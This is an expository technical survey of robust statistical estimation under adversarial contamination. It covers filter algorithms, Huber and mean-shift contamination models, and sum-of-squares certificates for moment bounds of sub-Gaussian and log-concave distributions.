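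These errors are in the Mahalanobis norm, which measures distance in units of the standard deviation in each direction. For covariances, it is the Frobenius norm of the difference after rescaling the data so that Σ becomes the identity. Li and Ye (2020), in *Robust Gaussian Covariance Estimation in Nearly-Matrix Multiplication Time*, recall that for two nearby Gaussians with mean zero this norm equals the total variation distance up to constants. The analyst estimates the mean last, by rescaling the data with the estimated covariance and running the ordinary filter. The error τ in the estimated covariance is of order ε log(1/ε), and it adds only about √(ετ), or ε√log(1/ε), to the error in the mean. Together, the estimated mean and covariance define a Gaussian within total variation distance of order ε log(1/ε) of the true one.

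This takes about d²/ε² points. With d = 100 and ε = 0.05, that is four million, compared with 40,000 when the covariance is known. Estimating the covariance this accurately requires d²/ε² points even when the data are clean. Handling outliers also adds little computing time. Li and Ye's algorithm is slower than computing an ordinary sample covariance by only logarithmic factors, one of which involves the ratio of the largest variance to the smallest.

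### Removing the logarithm when the adversary only adds points

With a known covariance, the filter's error on Gaussian data is ε√log(1/ε), while the median achieves error of order ε in one dimension. *Robustly Learning a Gaussian* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2017) achieves order ε in high dimensions against an adversary who can inspect the sample but can only add points. This model covers Huber contamination.

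They attribute the gap to the filter using only one direction at a time. If the adversary places every outlier on one side of the mean, about √(2 log(1/ε)) standard deviations away, the filter cannot remove them without also removing about as many inliers.

Outliers are easier to separate from inliers using several directions together than using one. For Gaussian inliers, the sum of a point's squared distances from the mean along k perpendicular directions averages k, and its spread relative to k shrinks as k grows. Along one direction, one inlier in a hundred has a squared distance above 6.6. Across 20 directions, one in a hundred has a total above 37.6, which is only 1.9 per direction. When k is of order log(1/ε), the cut-off for removing points, measured per direction, no longer depends on ε, so the surviving outliers add only order ε to the average variance along those directions. An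 excess variance λ contributes √(ελ) to the error in the mean, so when λ is of order ε, the error is also of order ε.

This controls only the average over the k directions, and the outliers may still be concentrated in a few of them. The algorithm therefore filters until fewer than k directions have too much variance, and uses the sample mean in all other directions. In the remaining subspace, it takes the median along every direction in a fine grid. The number of grid directions is exponential in k, but k is of order log(1/ε), so the number is polynomial in 1/ε. Each median confines the true mean to a slab that extends about 1.25ε on either side of the median. The centre of the smallest ball containing the intersection of the slabs is within about 1.77ε of the mean, and no estimator can guarantee better than 1.25ε.

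The restriction to added points matters because extra points can only raise the variance. An adversary who also deletes inliers from the tails can cancel the increase, and there is evidence that no efficient algorithm can then avoid the logarithmic factor. For the same reason, the algorithm must not discard more than about an ε/log(1/ε) fraction of the inliers.

This result needs more than light tails. If the inliers follow a Gaussian with its top ε of probability mass removed, a Huber adversary can draw the outliers from exactly the missing part, so the data look like clean draws from the full Gaussian, which has a higher mean. An analyst can rule out this case only by knowing that the inliers' upper tail has not been cut off.

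The 2017 analysis requires a number of points that grows as d⁶/ε². *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Gaussians with Huber Contamination* (Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues, 2023) reduced this to about d/ε², with a running time almost proportional to the size of the dataset. Its algorithm picks directions at random, favouring those with high variance. If the directions are nearly perpendicular, it filters along all of them at once. If they nearly coincide, a few directions must dominate the covariance, so it sets one aside and continues in the rest of the space. The slower 2017 method is then needed only for the directions set aside.

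The same paper extends the result to linear regression, where the inputs X are Gaussian and y is β·X plus Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ. If points are selected suitably by their value of y, their inputs are nearly Gaussian with a mean proportional to β, so the mean estimator recovers β. This was the first polynomial-time method with error of order σε. In *Robust Sparse Estimation for Gaussians with Optimal Error under Huber Contamination*, Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues (2024) achieved error of order ε for a mean with only s non-zero coordinates, using about s²/ε² points, up to logarithmic factors.

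An unknown covariance is harder because the relevant quantities are weighted sums of squares, which are skewed, so their median differs from their mean. The 2017 paper works around this by using the exact distribution of these sums. It learns the whole Gaussian to total variation error of order ε, but its running time grows faster than any polynomial in 1/ε. Li and Ye listed a polynomial-time version as an open problem.

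With unlimited computing time, an error of order ε is possible under strong contamination too, and it grows slowly as outliers approach half the data. Peng and Neykov (2026), in *Minimax Rates for Robust Gaussian Mean Estimation Near the Breakdown Point*, prove that the contamination error is of order ε√log(e/(1−2ε)), which at ε = 0.49 is about 1.1 standard deviations, ignoring constants. The sampling error increases more, because n points are only about as informative as (1−2ε)n clean ones, or 200 clean points for a sample of 10,000 at ε = 0.49.

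### Outliers that are shifted copies of inliers

More data does not remove any of the limits so far, but they disappear if the outliers have the same shape as the inliers. In mean-shift contamination, each point is drawn with probability 1−ε from N(μ, I), the Gaussian with mean μ and identity covariance, and otherwise from N(z, I), where the adversary can choose a different centre z for each point. The model comes from multiple hypothesis testing, where most test statistics share one baseline and real effects shift the others.

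Every observation is now a centre plus Gaussian noise, and more than half of the centres are exactly μ. With unlimited data, the analyst would know the distribution of the observations, could remove the effect of the noise by deconvolution, and would find a point mass of at least 1−ε at μ. A Huber adversary prevents this by adding points whose distribution could not come from adding Gaussian noise to any set of centres.

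With finite data, the error depends on how well the blur can be undone. The standard tool is the characteristic function, the average of e^(2πiωx) over the data at a frequency ω. The characteristic function of a sum of independent variables is the product of their characteristic functions, so dividing the data's function by the noise's leaves that of the centres. Changing μ by r alters this quotient by an amount of order rω, while the outliers can mask changes of order ε. Locating μ within r therefore requires frequencies of about ε/r. But the Gaussian's characteristic function, e^(−2π²ω²), is tiny at such frequencies, so dividing by it magnifies the sampling noise. The number of points needed grows as e^(O((ε/r)²)), so halving the error raises the required sample size to its fourth power, for example from a thousand points to a trillion.

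Until 2025, every known method for high dimensions searched exponentially many directions. Diakonikolas, Iakovidis and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Multivariate Robust Mean Estimation Under Mean-Shift Contamination*, gave the first efficient algorithm:

1. Find μ to within a constant with an ordinary robust estimator, and use that estimate as the origin.
2. Compute the average of xxᵀ with the noise's contribution subtracted, giving each point a weight that falls exponentially with its squared length.
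3. Keep only the directions in which this matrix is large, and repeat within them.
4. When about 1/r² dimensions remain, search them exhaustively.

Without the weights, the matrix in the second step would average zzᵀ over all the centres z. The inliers contribute (1−ε)μμᵀ, and the outliers can only add to this. In directions where the matrix is small, the remaining error in μ is therefore small too, and the first estimate can be kept. The weights stop distant outliers from making the matrix large in too many directions. The algorithm tolerates any ε up to 0.49, does not need its value as input, and uses about d/r² + 2^(O(1/r²)) points. The exponential term is unavoidable even in one dimension.

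Diakonikolas, Iakovidis and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Complexity Bounds for Robust Mean Estimation with Mean-Shift Contamination*, determined which other shapes allow the error to vanish. For every possible error in μ, there must be a frequency at which the error is detectable and the noise's characteristic function is not too close to zero. If its size there is at least κ, about d/κ² points suffice, and at least some power of 1/κ is necessary. Their upper bounds, with logarithmic factors omitted, are:

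| Shape of inliers and outliers | Points sufficient for error r | Effect of halving r |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | d·e^(O((ε/r)²)) | exponent grows fourfold |
| Laplace | dε²/r⁴ | 16 times as many |
| Uniform on [−1, 1], one dimension | 1/r | twice as many |

The Gaussian needs the most data of the three because it is the smoothest. The corner of the Laplace density and the edges of the uniform density remain detectable after blurring and show where the centre is. For the density proportional to (sin(πx)/(πx))², whose characteristic function is exactly zero above frequency 1, no amount of data brings the error below about ε.

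These sample sizes are for an exhaustive search over candidate means. *Learning Mixture Models via Efficient High-dimensional Sparse Fourier Transforms* (2026) gives an efficient algorithm for distributions whose characteristic functions decay slowly, such as the Laplace. Other restrictions on the adversary can make the error vanish for Gaussian inliers. *High-Dimensional Gaussian Mean Estimation under Realizable Contamination* (2026) covers one that allows estimation even when ε exceeds one half.

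### Symmetry in place of a Gaussian

Much of the benefit for mean estimation comes from symmetry. In *Robust Mean Estimation Without Moments for Symmetric Distributions*, Novikov, Steurer and Tiegel (2023) achieve the filter's Gaussian rate, ε√log(1/ε), under strong contamination for symmetric distributions with arbitrarily heavy tails. One such distribution has independent Cauchy coordinates. Its tails are too heavy for the mean to exist, so the target is the centre of symmetry.

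The result assumes that each coordinate is symmetric about the centre and has at least 1% of its mass within a distance ρ of the centre. It also assumes that the signs of the deviations are independent of one another and of their sizes. The error is then of order ρε√log(1/ε). Reaching it takes only about log d times as many points as a Gaussian needs.

The method combines filtering with the Huber loss, whose derivative equals the deviation up to a cut-off and is constant beyond it. This clips heavy tails to bounded values. Clipping would shift the average of a skewed distribution, but under symmetry the clipped deviations from the true centre still average to zero. Their signs are also independent, so they have sub-Gaussian tails in every direction and the filter can work on them. With d^(O(log(1/ε))) points, the error falls to order ε.

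Symmetry helps less when the covariance is unknown. Novikov and colleagues also study elliptical distributions, which are linearly stretched spherically symmetric distributions. If the stretching is unknown, their error is ε^(1−1/(2k)) from roughly d^k points. Ignoring constants, the error for k = 2 and ε = 0.01 is 0.032, which is better than √ε = 0.1 but worse than the 0.021 that a Gaussian allows with a similar number of points. They attribute the difference to the fact that covariance algorithms rely on relations between Gaussian moments. However, *Nearly Optimal Robust Covariance and Scatter Matrix Estimation Beyond Gaussians* (Novikov, 2025) has since matched the Gaussian covariance guarantee for many elliptical distributions.

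### When the inliers are only roughly Gaussian

If the inliers' distribution is within total variation distance t of a Gaussian, the mismatch can be treated as additional outliers under strong contamination. The total variation error therefore grows only from ε log(1/ε) to (ε+t) log(1/(ε+t)). But the algorithm learns the nearby Gaussian, whose covariance may differ from that of the inliers.

If the target is the inliers' own covariance, the inliers must satisfy the Gaussian moment formula. Student's t distribution with ten degrees of freedom looks much like a Gaussian, but the square of a variable drawn from it has variance 3σ⁴ instead of 2σ⁴. The second stage of covariance estimation then uses a baseline that is wrong by a constant factor, so only the first stage's error of √ε is guaranteed. According to Diakonikolas and Kane, that guarantee holds whenever the covariance suitably bounds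 the fourth moments.

The order-ε guarantee under Huber contamination tolerates less mismatch, because a mismatch can include missing inliers as well as extra ones. The argument still works if about an ε/log(1/ε) fraction of the inliers is missing, which is 0.2% at ε = 0.01. Beyond that, the analyst has to use the strong-contamination guarantee, which includes a logarithm. The 2023 version does not need an exact Gaussian, but it needs symmetric sub-Gaussian projections with enough density near the median, and sums of squares that concentrate as a Gaussian's do. Even a skewness of 0.1 puts the median about 0.017 standard deviations from the mean, which is more than the entire contamination error at ε = 0.01. Novikov and colleagues' estimator has the same weakness, because the point it finds for skewed inliers need not be the mean.

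Results for mean-shift contamination depend most on the exact Gaussian shape. At a frequency where the Gaussian's characteristic function has fallen to 0.001, an error of 0.001 in the assumed function changes the quotient by 1, which is as large as the whole signal from the spike. More data does not help, because the error is in the model. If the inliers may differ arbitrarily from a Gaussian by t, the mismatch can look the same as a shift of order t in the mean, and the estimation error can no longer go to zero.

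## How sum-of-squares certificates turn moment bounds into algorithms

With an unknown covariance, the filter's error stays at order √ε because outliers can shift the mean without making the variance look abnormal. They are easier to detect from the fourth moment. In the earlier example, a fraction ε = 0.001 of outliers sits 22 units out along some direction v, yet the variance along v is only 1. But the average fourth power of the distance from the mean along v is about 234, compared with 3 for a Gaussian of variance 1. If the analyst knows that this average is at most 3 in every direction, the adversary has to move the outliers in to about 7 units, which reduces the shift in the mean from 0.022 to 0.007.

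Finding the direction v that maximises a moment is harder for the fourth moment than for the variance. The variance is a quadratic polynomial in the coordinates of v, and an eigenvalue computation finds its maximum. The fourth moment is a polynomial of degree 4, and no efficient method is known for maximising such polynomials in general. Storozhenko (2026), in *On the SoS Certifiability of Log-Concave Distributions*, notes that under a standard hardness assumption even roughly approximating the maximum takes more than polynomial time.

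Kothari and Steurer (2017), in *Outlier-robust moment-estimation via sum-of-squares*, and Hopkins and Li (2017), in *Mixture Models, Robustness, and Sum of Squares Proofs*, independently found a way around this. Both strengthen the assumption slightly by requiring the moment bound to have a short algebraic proof that a computer can search for.

### Moment bounds with a certificate

Let m be an even number and B a constant, and write ⟨X−μ, v⟩ for the dot product of X−μ with v. A distribution with mean μ is certifiably bounded if

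B^m‖v‖^m − average of ⟨X−μ, v⟩^m = q₁(v)² + q₂(v)² + … + q_N(v)²

for some polynomials q₁, …, q_N. Squares are never negative, so the identity proves that the m-th moment is at most B^m in every direction of unit length. The right-hand side is called a sum-of-squares certificate. This is the definition in Diakonikolas, Hopkins and colleagues (2024), in *SoS Certifiability of Subgaussian Distributions and its Algorithmic Applications*. It is slightly stricter than the 2017 versions, which also allowed proofs that hold only for vectors of length 1.

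When m = 4, let z be the list of all products v_i v_j, of which there are 5,050 in 100 dimensions. Any polynomial in v whose terms all have degree 4 can be written as zᵀQz for a symmetric matrix Q. If Q has no negative eigenvalues, the polynomial is a sum of squares, and the eigenvectors of Q give those squares. Many different matrices Q give the same polynomial because, for example, v₁² times v₂² equals the square of v₁v₂. Searching for a certificate therefore means searching for a Q that matches the polynomial's coefficients and has no negative eigenvalues. This is a semidefinite program, a type of convex optimisation problem that standard methods solve in polynomial time.

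When m = 2, the only possible Q is B² times the identity minus the covariance matrix. A certificate therefore exists exactly when the largest eigenvalue of the covariance is at most B², which is the test the filter uses. When m is 4 or more, a polynomial can be non-negative everywhere without being a sum of squares, so a true moment bound may have no certificate. Many familiar distributions do have certificates, including every sub-Gaussian distribution.

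For a standard Gaussian, the fourth-moment certificate takes a few lines. Expand (v₁X₁ + … + v_dX_d)⁴, where the coordinates X_i are independent with variance 1. Every term with an odd power of some X_i averages to zero. The terms v_i⁴X_i⁴ average to 3v_i⁴, and the terms 6v_i²v_j²X_i²X_j² average to 6v_i²v_j². The fourth moment is therefore

3 Σ v_i⁴ + 6 Σ_{i<j} v_i²v_j² = 3(v₁² + … + v_d²)² = 3‖v‖⁴.

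For any B⁴ ≥ 3, the difference B⁴‖v‖⁴ − 3‖v‖⁴ is a single square, (√(B⁴−3)·‖v‖²)². If each coordinate is instead a fair coin flip between 1 and −1, its fourth moment is 1, and the same expansion gives a fourth moment of 3‖v‖⁴ − 2Σv_i⁴ in direction v. Subtracting this from 3‖v‖⁴ gives the certificate for B⁴ = 3, which is the sum of the d squares (√2·v_i²)².

The algorithm needs the clean sample itself to have a certificate. Kothari and Steurer show that if the distribution has one, a sample of at least about (d log d)^(m/2) points also has one, with a slightly larger constant. The exponent is m/2 because the products of m/2 coordinates form a vector with d^(m/2) entries. The sample average of that vector's outer product with itself must be close to its expected value in every direction, which takes at least about as many points as the vector has entries.

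### Searching for a plausible clean sample

Let y₁, …, y_n be the corrupted data. Kothari and Steurer's method looks for a candidate clean sample x′₁, …, x′_n, together with a weight w_i for each point, subject to four conditions:

- Each weight is 0 or 1, which the equation w_i² = w_i expresses.
- The weights add up to (1−ε)n.
- w_i(y_i − x′_i) = 0, so the candidate agrees with the data wherever the weight is 1.
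- The candidate's m-th moment has a sum-of-squares certificate with constant B.

Certificates first help with the last condition, which requires the moment to be at most B^m in each of infinitely many directions. With a certificate, the program treats the coefficients of q₁, …, q_N as further unknowns and requires the two sides of the identity to have equal coefficients. This replaces the infinitely many requirements with finitely many polynomial equations. The true clean sample satisfies all of them, so the system has a solution.

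Hopkins and Li use only the weights, so their candidate is a subset of (1−ε)n observed points. The surviving inliers are a valid choice because deleting points barely raises an average of even powers. Both methods resemble Steinhardt and colleagues' exponential-time search for a large resilient subset, but they require certified moment bounds instead of resilience.

Neither method requires identity covariance, because the analyst only has to bound the m-th moment from above, whatever the variance in each direction.

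### Any two candidates have nearly the same mean

Suppose first that computing time is unlimited and the analyst has found a candidate sample, with mean μ′, that satisfies the conditions. Let μ₀ be the mean of the clean sample. Each of these samples agrees with the data on all but εn points, so the two differ on at most 2εn points. Only those points contribute to the difference between the means.

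Let D be that difference along some unit direction v. Measure every point of each sample from its own sample's mean. After this recentring, the points on which the samples differ account for at least (1−2ε)D of the gap. Hölder's inequality bounds their contribution by two factors. One is their share of the sample raised to the power 1−1/m, which is at most (2ε)^(1−1/m). The other is the m-th root of the m-th moment of the recentred differences, which is at most 2B, since each sample supplies at most B. Therefore

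(1−2ε)D ≤ 2B(2ε)^(1−1/m).

For fixed m and B, the error is of order ε^(1−1/m), the best possible order under a bound on m-th moments. With m = 2, this is √ε. The argument does not require identifying the outliers. A candidate may keep some of them, but only if they lie close enough to satisfy the moment bound, so they cannot move the mean far.

### Pseudoexpectations

Finding a candidate still means solving a system of polynomial equations, which is NP-hard in general. The algorithm avoids this by looking for a weaker object. A probability distribution over candidates would be just as useful as a single candidate, because each candidate's mean is close to μ₀ and so is their average. Any such distribution assigns an average value to every polynomial in the unknowns. A pseudoexpectation of degree ℓ, written Ẽ, also assigns a number to every polynomial of degree up to ℓ, but it only has to follow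 a few of the rules that real averages obey:

- It is linear, and Ẽ[1] = 1.
- Ẽ[q²] ≥ 0 for every polynomial q of degree up to ℓ/2.
- If the conditions on the candidate require a polynomial to be zero, Ẽ gives zero for every multiple of it, up to degree ℓ.

These rules do not guarantee that the numbers come from a real distribution. For example, suppose three people each join one of two teams. At least two must share a team, so at most two of the three pairs are on different teams. Yet a degree-2 pseudoexpectation can give each pair a "probability" of 3/4 of being on different teams, for a total of 2.25 pairs.

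In exchange, a pseudoexpectation is much easier to find. The numbers Ẽ assigns to products of unknowns form a matrix, and the rule about squares holds exactly when that matrix has no negative eigenvalues. The other rules are linear equations in its entries, so finding Ẽ is again a semidefinite program.

The estimate is Ẽ[μ′], the pseudoexpectation of the candidate's mean. It is accurate if the argument about overlapping samples has a sum-of-squares proof. Such a proof shows, for each unit vector v, that δ² − ⟨μ′−μ₀, v⟩² equals a sum of squares plus multiples of polynomials that the constraints set to zero. Applying Ẽ to both sides gives Ẽ⟨μ′−μ₀, v⟩² ≤ δ². Pseudoexpectations, like ordinary expectations, satisfy (Ẽ[p])² ≤ Ẽ[p²], so Ẽ[μ′] is within δ of μ₀ in every direction, even if no distribution over candidates corresponds to Ẽ.

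It remains to check that each step of the argument has such a proof. For the overlap, let r_i be 1 if the clean sample agrees with the data at point i, and 0 otherwise. The two samples can differ at i only if w_i r_i = 0. Since all these numbers are 0 or 1,

(1−w_i) + (1−r_i) − (1−w_i r_i) = (1−w_i)(1−r_i) = [(1−w_i)(1−r_i)]²,

which is a square. Adding over all points shows that the samples differ on at most 2εn of them.

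For m = 2, Hölder's inequality is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, and a classical identity proves it:

(Σa_i²)(Σb_i²) − (Σa_ib_i)² = Σ_{i<j}(a_ib_j − a_jb_i)².

Hopkins and Li obtain the version they need for higher m by applying Cauchy–Schwarz repeatedly. The last step uses the moment bound for both samples, and certificates help a second time by providing the sum-of-squares proofs this step requires. If the clean sample had small moments but no certificate, the proof would have a gap here.

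The proof refers to the clean sample, which the analyst never sees. The algorithm doesn't need to compute the proof, which only has to exist, because it just solves the semidefinite program and outputs Ẽ[μ′]. Hopkins and Li contrast this proof with the usual way of showing that data determine a parameter, which is to bound the probability of mistaking each wrong value for the true one and then add up those probabilities. Such arguments almost never have short sum-of-squares proofs, so they give no efficient algorithm.

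### Covariances and higher moments

Kothari and Steurer apply the same reasoning to squares and higher powers of the data. They state the moment bound relative to the variance in each direction, so the error of their mean estimate in each direction is bounded by a multiple of the standard deviation in that direction. Their covariance estimate gives the variance in every direction to within a factor of 1±δ, where δ is of order mε^(1−2/m). Ignoring constants and the factor m, δ at ε = 0.01 is 0.1 for m = 4 and 0.046 for m = 6.

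This guarantee is weaker than the Gaussian one, which also bounds the error in Frobenius norm, where errors in different directions add up. Kothari and Steurer show that certified moments cannot give such a bound. One example pairs a standard Gaussian with a mixture in which an ε share of the points has variance ε^(−2/m) in every direction. Both have certified m-th moments, and an adversary can make them indistinguishable. Their variances differ by about ε^(1−2/m) in each of d directions, so their covariances are about √d·ε^(1−2/m) apart in Frobenius norm.

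Estimates of higher moments are useful because many learning algorithms take only moments as input. One is independent component analysis, which separates linearly mixed signals, such as several voices picked up by several microphones. A single extreme outlier can ruin the ordinary fourth moments it relies on. Using robust moment estimates, Kothari and Steurer recover the mixing directions with an error of order ε^(1−4/m), independent of the dimension. The error shrinks with ε only if m is greater than 4.

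### What each extra pair of moments costs

The table uses ε = 0.01 and d = 100. The third column is the bound on D derived above, with a standard Gaussian's moments for B^m (1, 3 and 15). The semidefinite version has larger constants because its proof cannot take m-th roots and needs cruder inequalities. The last column is Kothari and Steurer's (d log d)^(m/2), without constants.

| Moment m | ε^(1−1/m) | Bound on the error, with constants | Points needed for a certificate |
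|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.29 | 460 |
| 4 | 0.032 | 0.14 | 210,000 |
| 6 | 0.022 | 0.12 | 98 million |

The bound halves when the number of moments rises from two to four, but falls by only about 14% from four to six, while the number of points grows by a factor of 460. For m = 2, ordinary sampling error affects the number of points needed more than the certificate does, since reducing that error to √ε already takes about 10,000 points.

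The bound rises again beyond m = 8 because the growth of B, roughly as √m, outweighs the remaining gain from the exponent. Hopkins and Li recommend m of about 2 log(1/ε), which is 9.2 here. The error is then of order ε√log(1/ε), the best possible for sub-Gaussian inliers. But the required sample size grows as d^(O(log(1/ε))), faster than any fixed power of d as ε shrinks. When the inliers are Gaussian, the filter-based methods reach the same error with about d²/ε² points, even if the covariance is unknown.

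The running time grows faster still, which Storozhenko gives as (nd)^poly(m), where poly(m) is some polynomial in m. The algorithm is efficient in the sense that, for fixed m, this is polynomial in n and d. The large sample is probably unavoidable, since Diakonikolas and colleagues cite evidence that any efficient algorithm with error ε^(1−1/m) needs a sample size that grows as d to a power proportional to m.

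These computational demands explain why hardly anyone runs the algorithms. For m = 4 and d = 100, the table gives 210,000 points. Even in Hopkins and Li's formulation, which has only one weight per point, the matrix of pseudoexpectations needs at least one row for every pair of points, or about 22 billion rows. The filter uses a 100-row covariance matrix. In 10 dimensions, the table's formula gives about 530 points, which still require 140,000 rows, far more than general-purpose semidefinite solvers usually handle. The analyst also has to choose m, B and ε in advance. If B is too small, the program may have no solution, and if it is too large, the guarantee weakens in proportion.

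*Principled Approaches to Robust Machine Learning and Beyond* (Li, 2018), a doctoral thesis that covers both approaches, shows the same divide. The experiments, including those on genetic data and image classifiers with planted backdoors, are in the chapters on filtering, while the sum-of-squares chapter is purely theoretical.

*SoS Degree Reduction with Applications to Clustering and Robust Moment Estimation* (2021) speeds up robust moment estimation by lowering the degree of the proofs, without changing the standard sum-of-squares algorithm. It also describes work that replaces the large semidefinite program with eigenvector computations using the same high-degree moments. Hopkins and Li hoped their own results would lead to practical algorithms in this way. Such replacements can be fast, but researchers usually have to design each one for a specific problem by studying how the semidefinite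 program behaves on it.

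## Which distributions have certificates

Sum-of-squares estimators have guarantees only when the moment bounds of the inlier distribution have certificates. In 2017, researchers knew of few such distributions beyond those whose moments they could write out by hand. The known examples now include every sub-Gaussian and every log-concave distribution.

The first examples had either independent coordinates or rotational symmetry. When the coordinates are independent, expanding the moment gives a certificate directly, as it did for coin flips. Under rotational symmetry, the m-th moment has the same value c for every unit vector. For a general vector v it is c‖v‖^m, so B^m‖v‖^m minus the moment is a sum of squares whenever B^m is at least c. Diakonikolas and colleagues list operations that roughly preserve certificates and so give further examples: linear transformations, adding independent variables,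 mixing distributions whose means are close, and slightly perturbing the moments.

### Distributions without gaps

Kothari and Steinhardt (2017), in *Better Agnostic Clustering via Relaxed Tensor Norms*, added a much larger class. A distribution satisfies a Poincaré inequality with constant σ if, for every differentiable function f,

variance of f(X) ≤ σ² × average of ‖∇f(X)‖².

Under this inequality, f(X) can vary a lot only if f is steep somewhere the distribution has mass. For a Gaussian, the smallest σ² for which the inequality holds is the largest variance in any direction. Strongly log-concave distributions, whose log-density curves downward everywhere at least as sharply as some Gaussian's, also satisfy the inequality.

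Distributions with gaps do not satisfy the Poincaré inequality. Suppose half the mass lies in one cluster and half in another, with nothing in between. A function that equals 0 on one cluster and 1 on the other, and changes only in the gap, has variance 1/4 but zero gradient wherever there is data. No discrete distribution satisfies the inequality, for the same reason. Coin flips still have certificates, so the inequality is sufficient but not necessary for having one.

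The fourth-moment certificate takes three steps. Suppose X has mean zero and identity covariance.

1. Apply the inequality to f(x) = xᵀMx, where M is a symmetric matrix. The gradient is 2Mx, whose average squared length is 4‖M‖² in Frobenius norm, so the variance of XᵀMX is at most 4σ²‖M‖².
2. The difference between the two sides is a quadratic polynomial in the entries of M that is never negative. Every such polynomial is a sum of squares.
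3. Set M = vvᵀ. Then XᵀMX is ⟨X, v⟩², whose variance is the fourth moment minus ‖v‖⁴. The fourth moment is therefore at most (4σ²+1)‖v‖⁴, with a certificate.

For a standard Gaussian, σ = 1 and the certified bound is 5, compared with the true value of 3.

For higher moments, Kothari and Steinhardt use polynomials that average to zero, as do all their derivatives except the last. In one dimension, x³ − 3x works for the sixth moment of a symmetric distribution with variance 1. Its average is zero, so its average square equals its variance, which the Poincaré inequality bounds by σ² times the average square of its derivative, 3x² − 3. This derivative and the next one, 6x, also average to zero, so the inequality can be applied twice more, leaving the constant 6. The average of (x³ − 3x)² is therefore at most 36σ⁶. The leading term of this square is x⁶, and bounds on lower moments bound the other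 terms.

The method gives poor bounds when σ is large, even if the moments are small. Diakonikolas and colleagues give the example of an equal mixture of two Gaussians centred at zero, one with variance 0.5 in every direction and the other with variance 1.5. In d dimensions, the squared length ‖X‖² is about d/2 for half the points and 3d/2 for the rest, so its variance is about d²/4. The average squared gradient of ‖x‖² is only 4d, so σ² must be at least d/16. With d = 10,000, σ² is at least 625, and the best upper bound on the fourth moment that the three steps above can certify is about 2,500. The true value is 3.75 in every direction. The mixture does have a good certificate because it is rotationally symmetric, but the Poincaré argument does not provide it.

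### Every sub-Gaussian distribution

Kothari and Steinhardt asked whether all sub-Gaussian distributions have certificates, and noted that nobody knew the answer even for fourth moments. According to Diakonikolas and colleagues, many researchers expected that some sub-Gaussian distributions have none. One reason was that, under a common hardness assumption, sub-Gaussian bounds on any fixed number of moments do not guarantee a certificate.

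In 2024, Diakonikolas and colleagues proved that every sub-Gaussian distribution has one. Let s be the sub-Gaussian scale, so that the m-th root of the m-th moment is at most of order s√m in every direction of unit length. Their theorem states that, for some universal constant C and every even m, the polynomial

(Cs√m)^m‖v‖^m − average of ⟨X−μ, v⟩^m

is a sum of squares. The certified bound is thus only a constant factor above the one that defines a sub-Gaussian distribution. The theorem does not contradict the hardness result, because a sub-Gaussian distribution satisfies a bound on moments of every order. The proof needs orders up to roughly d times a power of log d, which are far too high to estimate from data.

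*Duality.* The proof starts from the pseudoexpectations of the previous section, applied now to the direction v instead of a candidate sample. The sums of squares of degree m form a closed convex cone. If a polynomial lies outside it, some hyperplane separates the two, and that hyperplane corresponds to a pseudoexpectation that gives the polynomial a negative value. A certificate therefore exists if, for a mean-zero sub-Gaussian Y and every degree-m pseudoexpectation Ẽ,

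Ẽ[average of ⟨Y, v⟩^m] ≤ (Cs√m)^m Ẽ[‖v‖^m].

Now draw a large sample Y₁, …, Y_n and use its average in place of the average over the distribution. Picking the worst Ẽ after seeing the sample can only increase the expected ratio of the two sides. It is therefore enough to bound the expected value of

max over Ẽ of Ẽ[(1/n) Σ⟨Y_i, v⟩^m] / Ẽ[‖v‖^m].

*Comparison with a Gaussian.* For any fixed set T of vectors, a theorem of Michel Talagrand bounds the expected maximum of ⟨t, Y⟩ over t in T by a constant times s times the expected maximum for a standard Gaussian vector. This extends the definition of a sub-Gaussian distribution, which compares Y with a Gaussian in one direction at a time, to the maximum over any set of directions. But the theorem requires expressions that are linear in Y. It already fails for quadratic ones, and the expression above contains m-th powers.

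*Making the expression linear.* Hölder duality rewrites the length of a vector as the maximum of a linear function. For example, the vector (3, 4) has length 5, which is also the largest value of 3w₁ + 4w₂ over vectors w of length 1, reached at (0.6, 0.8). The same works for the m-th root of a sum of m-th powers. Diakonikolas and colleagues carry this over to pseudoexpectations by adding one new unknown u_i for each sample point. The m-th root of Ẽ[Σ⟨Y_i, v⟩^m] then becomes the maximum of

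Ẽ′[Σ u_i^(m−1)⟨Y_i, v⟩] / (Ẽ′[Σ u_i^m])^(1−1/m),

where Ẽ′ ranges over all ways of extending Ẽ to the new unknowns. Setting u_i equal to ⟨Y_i, v⟩ attains the maximum, and Hölder's inequality, which has a sum-of-squares proof, rules out anything larger.

The data now enter linearly. The j-th coordinate of Y_i is multiplied by Ẽ′[u_i^(m−1)v_j] and a normalising factor, neither of which depends on the sample. The possible coefficient lists therefore form a fixed set T, as Talagrand's theorem requires. The n sample points, joined into one vector of length nd, are still sub-Gaussian because they are independent.

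Talagrand's theorem lets us replace every Y_i by a standard Gaussian vector, which multiplies the bound by a constant times s. Hölder's inequality then turns the linear expression back into the m-th moment of a Gaussian sample. A large Gaussian sample has a certificate of order √m, which completes the bound. A direct calculation would lose another factor of √m, so Diakonikolas and colleagues use a sharper version of Talagrand's theorem that treats the random fluctuations of the maximum separately. These fluctuations become negligible once n is a large enough power of d.

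The proof shows that a certificate exists but gives no formula for the squares. This is unusual in the field, but the estimators do not need a formula because they search for certificates with a semidefinite program.

For sub-Gaussian inliers with unknown covariance, the theorem reduces the best polynomial-time error from √ε to order √m·ε^(1−1/m), with a sample size that grows as a power of d^m. If the mean has only k non-zero coordinates, the sample size grows as a power of k^m instead and depends only logarithmically on the dimension d. The theorem also improves guarantees for regression, covariance estimation and clustering, because algorithms for those problems use the certificate as a black box.

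Sub-Gaussian data are still harder to handle than Gaussian data, for which filtering needs far fewer points. A sum-of-squares certificate that deleting a few points barely moves a sample's mean would be enough to estimate the mean. But Diakonikolas and colleagues point out that finding such a certificate appears to be harder than estimating the mean, even for a Gaussian sample.

### Log-concave distributions

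Log-concave distributions can have heavier tails than a Gaussian. For a centered exponential variable with variance 1, the m-th root of the m-th moment grows in proportion to m, rather than √m as for a Gaussian. At m = 10 it is 4.1, compared with 2.0 for a Gaussian. Talagrand's comparison fails for tails this heavy, even with a Laplace distribution in place of the Gaussian. Diakonikolas and colleagues therefore left open whether all distributions whose moments grow at this rate have certificates, even for m = 4.

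Storozhenko proved in October 2026 that all log-concave distributions have sum-of-squares certificates for their moment bounds. If the covariance is the identity, then (Cm)^m‖v‖^m minus the m-th moment in direction v is a sum of squares for every even m. The exponential distribution shows that the factor Cm cannot be replaced by one that grows more slowly than m.

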